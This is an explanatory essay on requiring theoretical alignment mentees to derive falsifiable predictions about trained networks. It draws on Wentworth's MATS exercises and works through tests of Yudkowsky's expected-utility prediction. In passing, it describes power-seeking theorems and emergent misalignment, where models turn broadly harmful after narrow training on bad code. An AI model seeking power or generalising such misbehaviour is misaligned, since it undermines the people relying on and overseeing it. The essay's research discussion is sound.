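# Requiring theoretical alignment mentees to derive predictions about real machine learning systems

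## Why mentors ask theorists for predictions about trained networks

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In the theoretical part of the field, researchers propose mathematical definitions of things like goals, agents and concepts, and try to prove theorems about them. Newcomers often learn this work under a mentor, in a programme lasting a few months. Some mentors ask mentees to work out what their theories imply about a neural network that somebody could train this week, and then to check whether those predictions hold.

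Suppose a mentee believes, borrowing an idea from biology, that changing environments select for modular systems, meaning systems that divide into parts which interact more within themselves than with each other. The mentor asks what this implies for a small program that reads handwritten digits. The mentee then has to decide what counts as a changing environment in the program's training and how to measure modularity. One answer is close to an experiment that a team under John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, proposed in 2022. The mentee could train one copy of the program to output the sum of two digits shown side by side, and train a second copy on a task that keeps changing. For a while the right answer might be twice the first digit plus the second, and later the first minus three times the second. Only the arithmetic changes, so a program with a separate part for arithmetic could adjust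 that part and leave the rest alone. If the mentee is right, the second copy should come out more modular than the first.

That last sentence could turn out to be false. The belief the mentee walked in with was too loose for that.

### The digit program in more detail

The program is a neural network, a mathematical function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights (with a few similar numbers) are the network's parameters. We write *w* for the list of parameters, *x* for the pixels of an image and *f(x; w)* for the number the network outputs.

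At first the parameters have random values and the outputs are nonsense. The loss is a single number for how bad they are. For the addition task one could use the average squared error over *n* examples, where *yᵢ* is the correct sum for image *xᵢ*:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

Training is the search for parameters that make the loss small, usually by gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer works out how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, then shifts all of them a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step replaces *w* with *w* − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the list of slopes and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The computer repeats this many thousands of times. A trained network is one whose parameters come from running an optimisation process like this on data, so no programmer picks the final values.

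The units in the layers between the pixels and the answer also take on values, and the pattern of those values for a given image is the network's internal representation of it. The mentee's prediction is about what happens inside the network. A network with distinct parts for reading digits and a network with no clearly separated parts might both add perfectly, with the same loss, and only someone who looked inside could tell them apart.

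### Few ways to find out that one is wrong

Theorists have had reasons not to work directly with trained networks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that did much of the early work, argued in its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* that most work on aligning smarter-than-human systems could hardly begin without working designs for them. It therefore chose to study problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face. Much of this research is now called agent foundations. A recent example is a project by Santiago Cifuentes, a fellow in a small theory programme called Dovetail, listed in *upcoming dovetail fellow talks and discussion*. Cifuentes extends a theorem that general agents contain models of their world to cover agents that act partly at random and worlds that the agent sees only in part.

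A mentor can spot a bad step in a beginner's proof, but a bad definition is harder to spot because everything proved from it may still be correct. Alex Altair, who runs Dovetail, concedes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that the field is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones to study.

Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) describes what this is like in practice. Four fellows put in about 1,000 paid hours over roughly three months. They wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. Altair attributes some of this to personal skill and some to the subject, and contrasts it with programmes whose projects have an empirical core. A team in those programmes can form a hypothesis, train a small model, run the experiment and analyse it within three months, and often has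 a coherent paper even when the result is unexpected. Altair also reports going three years without producing a research result, and being very unclear about Altair's own skill as a mathematical researcher. Mentees can't be getting much feedback if their mentor gets so little.

One cohort is limited evidence. Three months is short for any mathematics, and Altair found that most of that time went on getting people up to speed. But the cohort does show the gap that a prediction about a network is meant to fill.

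### A theorem can be valid and describe nothing that anyone trains

The clearest example is work on whether AI systems will seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov decision processes, which are model worlds made of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other rule earns more reward. The paper proves that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to seek power, for instance by keeping options open.

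The proof holds, but gradient descent takes a finite number of small steps from a random start, and nothing guarantees that it ends at or near an optimal policy. The sequel, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), acknowledges in its abstract that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward. Its theorems rest on a weaker condition, roughly that changing some parameter, such as a system's goal, can redirect the system's choices. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* is about the separate question of how much any of these theorems bears on real AI.

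A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. To predict something about a particular network, a theorist must also find out whether the network satisfies those premises. This usually requires an auxiliary assumption, a premise outside the theory, such as "this training run gets close enough to the optimum for the theorem to matter". Writing the assumption down is useful in itself, because it is often where the problem is.

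This is hard for a beginner, though. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that networks consist entirely of mathematics and code, so in principle theory should be able to predict them exactly. In practice they have millions to trillions of parameters, deeply nested nonlinear functions and messy data, and most discoveries come from exploration rather than from confirming a prediction. Among the exceptions Nguyen names, researchers have used theories of infinitely wide networks to predict how the best learning rate changes with model size. They can also forecast the final loss of a training run from model size, data and computing power by using scaling laws, which are regularities found by measurement. Engineers already track the quantities in both examples, but an alignment theorist usually wants to know about goals, concepts or modules,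 and there is often no agreed way to measure those.

### Three frameworks that touch on training

A framework here means a set of definitions, conjectures and theorems meant to describe a class of systems. Three frameworks are closely enough related to training that a theorist can answer a mentor who asks what they predict about trained networks.

A selection theorem is a theorem that systems produced by a given selection pressure will have a given property. The pressure might be gradient descent or something like natural selection. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes virtual worlds of the second kind, where small networks change only by mutation and there is no loss function. The mentee's belief about modularity is a conjecture of this type.

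In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth hypothesized that a wide variety of learning systems come to use roughly the same high-level concepts, including those humans use. They would share these concepts because of how the world itself works. For example, a box of gas holds a vast number of molecules, but soon after any measurement, only its energy, volume and particle count still help predict what the gas will do. Wentworth called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim.

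Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures a solution's effective complexity from how the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss threshold falls. A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) objected that SLT in its basic form misses much of how real networks learn, because Bayesian learning weighs all parameter settings at once, while gradient descent uses only information from around the current one.

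### Where the information comes from

Wentworth makes the general case for tying theory to experiment in *MATS Models* (2022), which describes how he trained participants in MATS, a mentored alignment research programme. He begins by asking where a researcher gets bits of information.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Suppose a definition of "agent" involves twenty independent either-or choices, such as whether an agent has one goal or several and whether it sees the whole state of the world. These choices allow 2²⁰ definitions, a little over a million, so singling one out takes twenty bits. Each further choice doubles the number of definitions. Wentworth's premise is that the space of theories is exponentially large and only an exponentially small fraction of it is true or useful, so a theorist needs a great many bits to find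 a good one. Checking proofs rules out only the theories that contradict themselves, but anyone can get more bits from the physical world by running an experiment.

The same arithmetic counts against experiment without theory. A digit network with thirty settings, each with two possible values, has over a billion versions, and a researcher who trained them all would still have to decide which of the thousands of parameters in each to examine. Wentworth calls this the high-dimensional worlds problem. With a good theory, a researcher can choose the few comparisons that rule out large regions of the space at once, as the mentee can with the fixed task and the changing one. Wentworth's model is Jason Crawford's history of the transistor, in which researchers noticed odd behaviour in semiconductors, explained it, built a device based on the explanation, found that the device didn't work as expected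 and went back to the theory, repeating the process several times.

This is a good argument for keeping theory and data close together, but a weaker one for pass-or-fail predictions. Wentworth recognizes this. A yes-or-no result supplies at most one bit, so he prefers experiments that give a broad view of a system, where the researcher may notice things that no hypothesis covered. Deriving a prediction is still useful before any network is trained, because a mentee who tries to derive a modularity score may find that the theory would fit any score.

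The evidence doesn't have to come from networks, either. Wentworth holds that everyday experience already contains plenty of evidence about most theories, and in *The Plan* he expects to learn about abstraction by checking the mathematics against ordinary physical systems. Networks have two advantages over a system such as a box of gas. Anyone can copy a network, rerun its training and read every parameter, and networks are the sort of thing alignment theory is ultimately supposed to be about.

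Altair fundamentally disagrees, arguing in *Agent foundations* that with agents "we're lacking understanding of the information we already have". In Altair's view, chemists needed a lot of data because ordinary observation could not settle what matter is made of, but a person who has lived among agents for decades may have seen enough. Altair compares this to Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936, Altair suspects without running experiments. A commenter replied that people and current AI models are both available for study, and that a theory of agency that yields no claims about either gives no reason to trust it about more powerful systems. The two sides disagree about whether past experience is enough to choose between rival definitions. The Turing analogy doesn't settle that, because it starts from a case where the definition turned out well.

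Even if Wentworth is right about the bits, mentees who must always produce a prediction about a network may start to choose theories that a small experiment can test, and drop the questions about far more capable systems that brought them to theory.

### Prediction, experiment and usefulness

Arguments about this practice often run together three separate demands.

A mentor may require a derived prediction, which is a statement of what an observer will find in some network, with the steps that derive it from the theory. The mentee can do this on paper and leave the training run to someone else. It is an advance prediction only if the mentee commits to it before anyone makes the observation. Fitting the theory to an already known result is called accommodation, and it is much easier.

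Requiring an experiment is different from requiring a prediction, because a mentee can run an experiment without predicting its result. For example, a mentee can compute the largest singular values of a matrix inside a network, along with their singular vectors, just to see what they are. The vectors give the directions in which the matrix stretches its inputs most, and the values give the amount of stretching. Wentworth recommends this kind of exploration.

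Usefulness to current AI systems is a separate test from deriving a prediction. The digit prediction would fail it, because people who build commercial models don't need to know how modular a toy addition model is. Plenty of useful work also involves no derived prediction. Nguyen describes modern AI as advancing largely through trial and error on benchmarks, with limited understanding of why its methods work.

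Once these demands are separated, the mentors disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Altair sees no role for experiments in agent foundations, and compares being asked for one to being asked for a soldered prototype. But the same post describes the field's task as starting from the known laws of computation and learning algorithms and figuring out what phenomena will occur. That task also requires deriving predictions, but about systems that in Altair's view did not exist in August 2025. Wentworth put an experimentalist on every team alongside the theorist. *MATS Models* strongly encourages thinking of tests and looking at data, but it doesn't require each theorist to derive a prediction about a trained network before going on.

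## How mentoring programmes have built the requirement in

Wentworth's MATS stream is a good example of what a mentor can ask for in practice, because he wrote up the design and a mentee later described going through the training. In the summer of 2022, he had three weeks of a three-month programme for training, but thought that teaching his own range of skills would take closer to a year. In *MATS Models*, he says he has no idea whether the exercises instil lasting skills, though participants told him they got a lot out of doing them once.

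### Teams of three

Each team had a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator". Wentworth paired specialists because few people are good at both theory and experiment.

The distillitator is part distiller, someone who rewrites research so that others can follow it, and part facilitator. Wentworth took the reason for having a facilitator from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though he had not checked that Soares would endorse his version. On this view, the hard step in theory is making a vague intuition precise enough to prove things about. At most two people can do that together, and one of them should only help the other explain. The helper asks for examples and repeats the idea back but doesn't offer solutions, because they could easily replace a half-formed idea with a different one by accident. Wentworth thinks good writing also depends on tracking what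 somebody else has in mind, so the distillitator writes up the team's work too.

Wentworth kept the teams to three because in a larger group somebody usually ends up watching. The experimentalist had to make sure that experiment code got written if nobody else was writing it, but he encouraged everyone to do some of everything. A theorist could still leave it to a colleague to derive predictions about a network, so a mentor who wants theorists to do this themselves would have to ask for it separately.

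### Finding something to look at

The exercise closest to such a request was Fast Experiment Design, in which mentees took a concept or argument and thought of quick ways to probe it. In line with his argument about bits, Wentworth told them to find a way of looking at the system that would make it obvious whether the idea was true, false or confused, rather than settle for a yes-or-no test.

Suppose a mentee suspects that one layer of a network passes on only a single number's worth of information. The mentee could test only that hypothesis, but Wentworth would rather they compute the largest singular values of the matrix that describes how the layer's outputs respond to its inputs. If one value is much larger than the others, nearly everything passes along one direction and the suspicion is right. If seven values are large and the rest are much smaller, the mentee learns that the information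 passes along about seven directions, whereas a yes-or-no test would have shown only that the suspicion was wrong.

The limit of one bit on a yes-or-no test applies to the average. If a mentee gives probability *p* to the answer "yes", the expected information from the test is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected information reaches one bit only when *p* is ½. A mentee who is 90 percent sure of the answer can expect about 0.47 bits. Being wrong would give them about 3.3 bits, but they see only a 10 percent chance of that.

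That is an argument against yes-or-no questions, but a prediction can be much more detailed than that. Before computing anything, a mentee could derive from a theory that the layer should have exactly seven large singular values. The mentee would then have an advance prediction and still be looking at the system in the way Wentworth recommends. Wentworth's instructions don't include deriving a prediction first.

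The exercise was also hard to pass on. Wentworth found that it relied heavily on his own feedback about whether a group's idea involved looking at the system or just answered a question. A requirement to write down a prediction is easier to pass on, because mentees can at least check whether they have written one.

### Evidence that people already have

In the Existing Evidence exercise, mentees took a claim and worked out what everybody should already have seen if it were accurate. Because they already knew the facts, they could fit the claim's implications to those facts instead of deriving them from the claim. Wentworth made this a little harder for people who had already thought a lot about a claim by asking them for implications unlike any they had considered before.

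He ran a longer training programme in late 2022, which a participant named Rohan describes day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. By then the exercise had become a search for analogies. Mentees picked a strategy for aligning AI and looked for its closest real-world equivalent. One strategy, debate, has AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Wentworth compared it to a jury trial, and thought it a bad sign for debate that juries are far from perfect at reaching the truth. Rohan was inclined to agree, but wanted to hear the best case for debate first.

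That caution seems right. The comparison counts against debate only if juries go wrong because two sides argue in front of them, rather than because of, for example, the rules about what evidence they may hear. Rohan also found that some proposals had no good analogy, and that the exercise gave little insight without one.

### A ball on a ramp, then a network

The later training lasted six weeks, with four online workshops a week, each about an hour long. At the end of the first week, participants made an advance prediction about a physical system rather than a neural network. Wentworth had set up a curved toy-car track on a table and would release a metal ball at the top. Small groups could ask him for measurements, then had to say how far from the end of the track to put a cup so that the ball would land in it, ideally on the first try.

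A group could apply mechanics correctly and still get this wrong by forgetting that the ball spins. Suppose the ball descends a height *H* on the ramp, leaves it horizontally and falls a further height *h* to the floor. If all the energy from the ramp goes into forward speed, the ball lands at a distance of 2√(Hh). But a solid ball that rolls without slipping puts two-sevenths of that energy into spin, and lands at about 1.69√(Hh). The group would put its cup 18 percent too far away, and would find out within a second or so.

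In the second week the mentees turned to a network and worked in the reverse order. They trained a basic classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and computed some of its properties. They then practised spotting how published experiments might mislead, in a session called "You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring". Two days after computing the properties, they ran many more experiments and plotted the results to try to work out what they had measured.

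Mentees could choose between two calculations. One was to find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. Each eigenvector is a direction in which the parameters could move, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. A large eigenvalue means the loss rises steeply, and one near zero means the parameters can move some way with almost no effect on the loss. Before the session, mentees had discussed posts about the breadth of basins, the regions around a solution where the loss stays low.

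The alternative was to find the singular values of the behavioural gradients. These form a matrix *J*, in which each row lists how much one output, for one image, would change if each parameter moved slightly. The two calculations are closely related. For the squared-error loss of the digit-adding program, where *rᵢ* is the error on image *i*, the Hessian is

H = (2/n) [ JᵀJ + Σ rᵢ ∇²f(xᵢ; w) ]

If the network fits every training example exactly, all the errors are zero and the second term disappears. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is then 2/n times the square of a singular value of *J*. Classifiers normally use a different loss, which makes the formula more complicated, but the eigenvalues and singular values are related in a similar way.

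Neither calculation is easy for a beginner. A small classifier with 784 input pixels, one layer of 100 units and 10 outputs has 79,510 parameters, so its full Hessian has more than six billion entries. Interpreting the result is even harder. The corner pixels in MNIST are blank in every image. If the code stores blank as zero, the weights attached to those pixels never affect the output, and each one adds a perfectly flat direction. A mentee who counted flat directions to see how simple the network's solution was would partly be counting weights attached to blank pixels.

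Rohan did not get very far on either practical day and reports that some others also struggled. Another participant commented that they had both had trouble finishing the same exercises in the time allowed. Wentworth agreed that many of the exercises needed more time. He added that his lectures on applied linear algebra covered some of what people had found difficult, but he had not recorded them in time for this cohort. Rohan ended up preferring theory and writing to experiments, but took the difficulty as a sign that it might be worth getting better at experiments.

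This is a problem for any mentor who wants theorists to check their own predictions, because checking is a separate skill that takes more than a week to learn. Rohan's account doesn't show whether making predictions would have helped, since it doesn't mention mentees writing down the eigenvalues they expected. The summer cohort had come close to this when they estimated how long each part of a program for computing singular values would take to run, and then ran it to check.

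### Definitions without claims

The conjecture workshop came closer to the step that a prediction depends on. In the summer version, one mentee tried to turn an intuitive argument into a mathematical conjecture while a partner pressed for examples. In Wentworth's example, a host who wants ten people in one room on one night has to send them all invitations with the same time and place. The general claim is that to steer part of the world into a small set of possible states, a system's actions must consistently "point in the same direction". The mentee then had to define each part of the claim formally and state the claim itself in mathematical terms. Finally, the mentee would picture the example changing in every way the mathematics allows, to check whether the formal version could vary in the same ways as the original idea.

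A finished conjecture assumes some properties and derives another from them, as the party example shows. Suppose there are 20 possible combinations of time and place. Ten guests can then be distributed in 20¹⁰ ways, and they are all together in only 20 of those, or about one in 500 billion. If every guest follows their invitation and all ten meet, then all ten invitations gave the same time and place.

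In the later training, many mentees found a precise version of some intuitive concept and stopped there, without conjecturing what it implied. Commenting on Rohan's account, Wentworth said "they didn't have an actual claim" and called this the only workshop whose implementation he had got qualitatively wrong. He had run it before with people selected differently, who needed different help. He thought he should have put much more emphasis on the need for two sets of properties, one assumed and one derived. Rohan couldn't quickly think of a suitable conjecture and used a statement that "didn't really make sense", but he found the exercise exciting and wanted to try it again.

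The same can easily happen with networks. Suppose a mentee defines modularity as the share of a network's total connection strength that lies within groups of units, and finds that a trained network scores 0.6. The mentee has defined and taken a measurement, but has not yet made a claim like the earlier one about changing and fixed tasks.

This is probably the best support for the requirement in anything Wentworth or his mentees wrote about the training. A mentor who had asked each of them for a prediction would have found out straight away which of them had no claim. The support is indirect, though, because a theorem about idealised agents, not networks, would also have supplied the missing half. Wentworth's mentees had already gone further in a project outside MATS. *Selection Theorems* (McDougall, 2022) collects the work of the modularity team Wentworth mentored at AI Safety Camp, a programme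 for small project teams, including ten proposed experiments.

### What theory streams ask for now

MATS now has a separate theory track. For autumn 2026, MATS described the track's goal as durable conceptual progress rather than experimental results on today's models. Fellows had to produce something concrete by the end of the programme, which could be a paper, a technical report, a conceptual write-up or a formal result. A fellow could therefore meet the requirement by proving a theorem, without mentioning a neural network. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows across the whole programme traditionally hand in a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end. The plan would be a natural place to commit to a prediction, but MATS doesn't ask for one there.

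Individual mentors focus more on networks. Paul Riechers, a physicist, and Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, run the research organisation Simplex and mentor a stream together. Their theory began with the finding that networks trained to predict the next token (roughly, the next word) internally represent the geometry of belief states. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of whatever is producing the data. In MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*, they suggest projects on how networks learn from examples in a prompt and how they behave with unfamiliar data, and they welcome mentees who are strong in mathematical modelling, engineering or both. They set no rule about predictions, and may not need one, since it would be hard to extend their theory without making some claim about what networks represent.

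Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, is more explicit about combining the two kinds of work. Its leaders, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, who trained in physics, expect most projects in their stream to have both a theoretical and an empirical part. In MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, they ask, among other questions, whether it is possible to predict what fraction of harmful code in the training data will cause emergent misalignment. This is when a model given further training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as harmful code, starts to behave badly in general. A fellow could answer with a number before training anything. But the two mentors also offer projects with no such answer, such as proving that a sampling method converges.

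Timaeus also avoided the trouble that Rohan ran into, but where Wentworth had paired specialists, it looked for experimental skill at admission and taught the theory afterwards. Applicants to an earlier version of the stream, described in MATS's *Developmental Interpretability*, spent about ten hours on a small open problem and wrote up how far they got. The mentors did not expect a solution. They gave priority to people with a software background who could get experiments running quickly on their own.

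Another stream in the autumn 2026 theory track studies when AI systems can prove that their outputs are correct. It mainly produces definitions, constructions and techniques, but its mentors test their intuitions with experiments on leading models and on tiny "fruit-fly" models, and their papers often pair a theorem with an experiment. The group does this by habit, and MATS doesn't present it as a condition for fellows.

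By contrast, MATS lists experience with experiments on small networks as optional for a London stream on mechanistic estimation. Mechanistic estimation means calculating from a system's structure a quantity that people usually estimate by random sampling. Yet this theory is easier to check than most. If a fellow calculates a network's average output from its weights, anyone can compare the result with the network's average output on a million random inputs. A mentor would hardly need to require a prediction, because every use of the method produces one.

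### No comparison of mentees with and without the requirement

No programme has published a comparison between mentees who had to derive predictions about networks and mentees who did not. MATS's published figures measure other things. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years and more than 150 papers, and says about 80 percent of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, but these figures combine all streams. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that mentors thought 77 percent of the scholars they evaluated could get a paper into a top conference within a year, which is a forecast about their own mentees. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) uses mentor evaluations and alumni publications from five cohorts to study how MATS chooses fellows.

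Comparing existing streams wouldn't help much, because their mentees differ before they start. Timaeus favoured people who could already run experiments. Iliad, which runs programmes in mathematical alignment research, said it would select applicants for autumn 2026 on estimated mathematical strength (*Announcing*). If Timaeus fellows went on to test more of their ideas on networks, admissions could explain it.

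A mentor could instead split a single stream at random, but the groups would be tiny. According to MATS's *Megan Kinniment*, the summer 2022 cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors. That is fewer than five fellows per mentor on average, so each group would have two or three. Counting papers would also favour the mentees who ran experiments, since a theorist who spends ten weeks finding out that a definition is wrong may have nothing to publish.

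## How to derive a prediction that could count against the theory

Many of Wentworth's mentees stopped at a definition and never made a claim. A mentee who has a claim must still make many decisions before an experiment on a network could prove it wrong. The mentor should ask about each decision before anyone trains a network, because it is easy to decide in the theory's favour once the result is known.

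A prediction from September 2021 is a good one to practise on. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was arguing by text chat with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about expected utility theory. The theory describes an agent that multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds these up for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted, and Yudkowsky offered a prediction about future AI. He said that if engineers train a big layered network until it solves lots of novel problems, it will tend to put weights on features of outcomes and on possible futures, and will then roughly multiply the two sets of weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans.

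Researchers have since run experiments that bear on this, but they had to make several choices that Yudkowsky's wording left open.

### The claim and the systems it covers

The mentee should first write down what the claim assumes and what it derives. For expected utility theory, the standard version is in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026). An agent compares lotteries, each of which gives the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. The theorem assumes that the agent's ranking satisfies four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking as probabilities change slightly, and independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change their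 order. It follows that there is a function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of

U(L) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

Yudkowsky doesn't assume the axioms, because the dispute is mostly about whether training produces networks that satisfy them. He assumes only that the network has become good at solving novel problems, and from that he derives behaviour like what the formula describes.

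A mentor can ask whether the prediction only restates one of the theory's assumptions. For example, if a mentee defines what a network values as whatever it chooses, then "capable networks choose what they value most" is true by definition and no experimental result could count against it.

The mentee then has to say which systems the claim covers. It helps to ask for one system that it covers and one that it doesn't, and whether the mentee would reclassify either if the result went against the theory. Solving "lots of novel problems" is a matter of degree, so it's unclear whether a given language model qualifies. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that language models aren't optimisers before reinforcement learning and have to be trained to act like optimisers. A mentee could reasonably exclude models without that training, but has to do so before seeing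 their scores.

### Auxiliary assumptions

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. To treat this as a test of Yudkowsky's prediction, a mentee has to assume that the values behind a model's answers also guide the rest of its behaviour. This assumption is easy to miss because people use the word "prefer" for both the answers and the behaviour.

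A mentor can find such assumptions by asking the mentee to suppose that the theory is right but the experiment fails anyway, and to explain why. A mentee who can't think of any explanation hasn't looked hard enough. A long list of assumptions that nobody could check separately is also a bad sign, because after a failure nobody would know whether the theory or one of the assumptions was wrong.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this prediction in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences in paired choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, using pairs of prompts that differed in the promised reward. In one prompt, the sponsor would fund something the model had ranked high if its entry won. In the other, the sponsor would fund something it had ranked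 low. If the rankings motivated the models, the first prompt should have produced better work. A panel of AI judges, who couldn't see the promises, preferred the work from the first prompt 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

A null result like this could mean that the models couldn't vary their effort or that the judges couldn't detect the difference. But when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to do well, quality rose reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations. The work got worse when the models were told that success would benefit a harmful cause, so they did respond to at least some promised consequences. A mentee should plan a check like this for any measure, by finding something that ought to change it and confirming that it does.

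### Something to measure

Mazeika and colleagues turned the models' choices into utilities by giving each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed one. They also tested the expected utility formula directly. If a model's choices give $100 a utility of 8 and $0 a utility of 2, for instance, then an even chance of either should get a utility of 5. The average gap between the two sides of the formula shrank as models became more capable.

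That seems to support Yudkowsky, but Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, note that philosophers often regard such representations as easy to construct, and chose a harder measure. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. If a model's values are coherent, its chance of choosing the outcome over a fixed alternative should never fall as the outcome gets better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed this test on 41.3 percent of the seven-step curves without reasoning and 58.6 percent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions. Before testing any model, they had another model check whether the versions ran from worse to better, and dropped 46 of 146 sets.

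Here the mentor asks how a system without the property would score. If the mentee doesn't know, the score means very little. For example, 41.3 percent is poor for a perfectly coherent agent. But it is far better than chance, because seven different numbers in random order have only a 1 in 5,040 chance of being in ascending order.

### The rival and the threshold

Random answering is a poor rival hypothesis because hardly anyone believes it. A better one is that language models imitate people's written preferences, and that more capable models do so more consistently. Someone who held this view would also expect preference cycles to become rarer as models improve. The trend Mazeika and colleagues found therefore does little to distinguish this view from Yudkowsky's, even though he would expect that trend. A mentor should ask whether a real opponent would agree with the mentee's description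 of what the opponent expects.

The opponent also has to be talking about the same measurement. On the "hot mess" theory, which Hägele and colleagues tested, more intelligent systems behave less coherently, which sounds like the reverse of Mazeika and colleagues' finding. But Hägele and colleagues measured something else. They split a model's error on a task into a consistent part and a scattered part, and defined incoherence as

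incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0 for incoherence, and one whose errors follow no consistent pattern scores 1. In tests of models from 2025, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned longer. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Neither set of results refutes the other, because a model could have perfectly consistent preferences and still make inconsistent mistakes in physics.

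The mentee next needs a threshold, the number that separates success from failure. A mentee who writes "largely" or "tends to" probably doesn't have one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) concludes that models largely satisfy the axioms of utility theory. The models score from 0.957 to 1.000 on transitivity, but they do not satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option shouldn't change how an agent chooses between the first two. Without a threshold, a theorist could report these results as either a success or a failure.

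Zhou and Ackerman counted a combination as a success only if its 95 percent confidence interval, widened to allow for 28 comparisons, lay entirely above 50 percent. Without the widening, 28 independent comparisons with no real effect would have about an even chance of producing at least one false success.

Finally, the mentee should write down what each outcome would change. A mentor could ask what the mentee will work on next week if the prediction fails. If the mentee would do the same work after a success, they aren't treating the experiment as a test.

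### How much a prediction is worth

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the theory makes the result than the rival does:

bits = log₂ [ P(result | theory) / P(result | rival) ]

Each positive bit doubles the odds in the theory's favour, and each negative bit halves them. Suppose the theory gives a result a probability of 0.9 and the rival gives it 0.6. Seeing that result provides log₂ 1.5, or about 0.6 bits, which moves even odds to three to two. If another result has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01, seeing it provides log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, and even odds become thirty to one. The second result would be much stronger evidence, but the theorist probably won't see it.

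| Prediction | Theory | Rival | Bits if it happens | Bits if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Risky | 0.3 | 0.01 | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Sharp | 0.9 | 0.1 | +3.2 | −3.2 |

If the theory is true, it gains about 1.1 bits on average from the risky prediction, compared with 0.3 from the safe one, so a risky prediction can be the better choice even though it will usually fail. But when it does fail, the theory loses only half a bit, because the theorist never thought the prediction likely to succeed. If the rival is true, the theory loses about 0.45 bits on average with either prediction. To give the theory a real chance of losing, a mentor should look for a prediction like the one in the third row, where the mentee is confident and an opponent is confident of the opposite.

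The probabilities are usually guesses, and the probability of the result under the rival account is the easiest to get wrong. If the mentee's theory gives the result a probability of 0.3, writing 0.01 for the rival where an opponent would have said 0.1 raises the apparent evidence for the theory from about 1.6 bits to 4.9. It's better to have someone who believes the rival account, or is at least willing to argue for it, supply that number.

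### Has expected utility theory predicted anything?

In the 2021 conversation, Ngo kept asking for predictions that had already succeeded. Yudkowsky replied that there weren't many, because people had usually reached the theory's deep predictions earlier by shallower routes. He gave the example of evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. Nobody is impressed, because everyone already knew that, but without evolution there would be no reason to expect organisms to want sex rather than to roll down hills. Similarly, he said, expected utility theory implies that people want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and combine the two when they act.

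Ngo accepted that fitting known facts counts for something. But he worried that people who see a theory fit beautifully tend to overestimate how much the facts support it, and he thought advance predictions were about the only reliable protection against this. The theory of evolution had produced many new predictions, so he expected the same of any theory as deep as Yudkowsky thought this one was. Yudkowsky answered that everyone had to reason from only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans. He added that he wasn't claiming the confidence he would have in thermodynamics.

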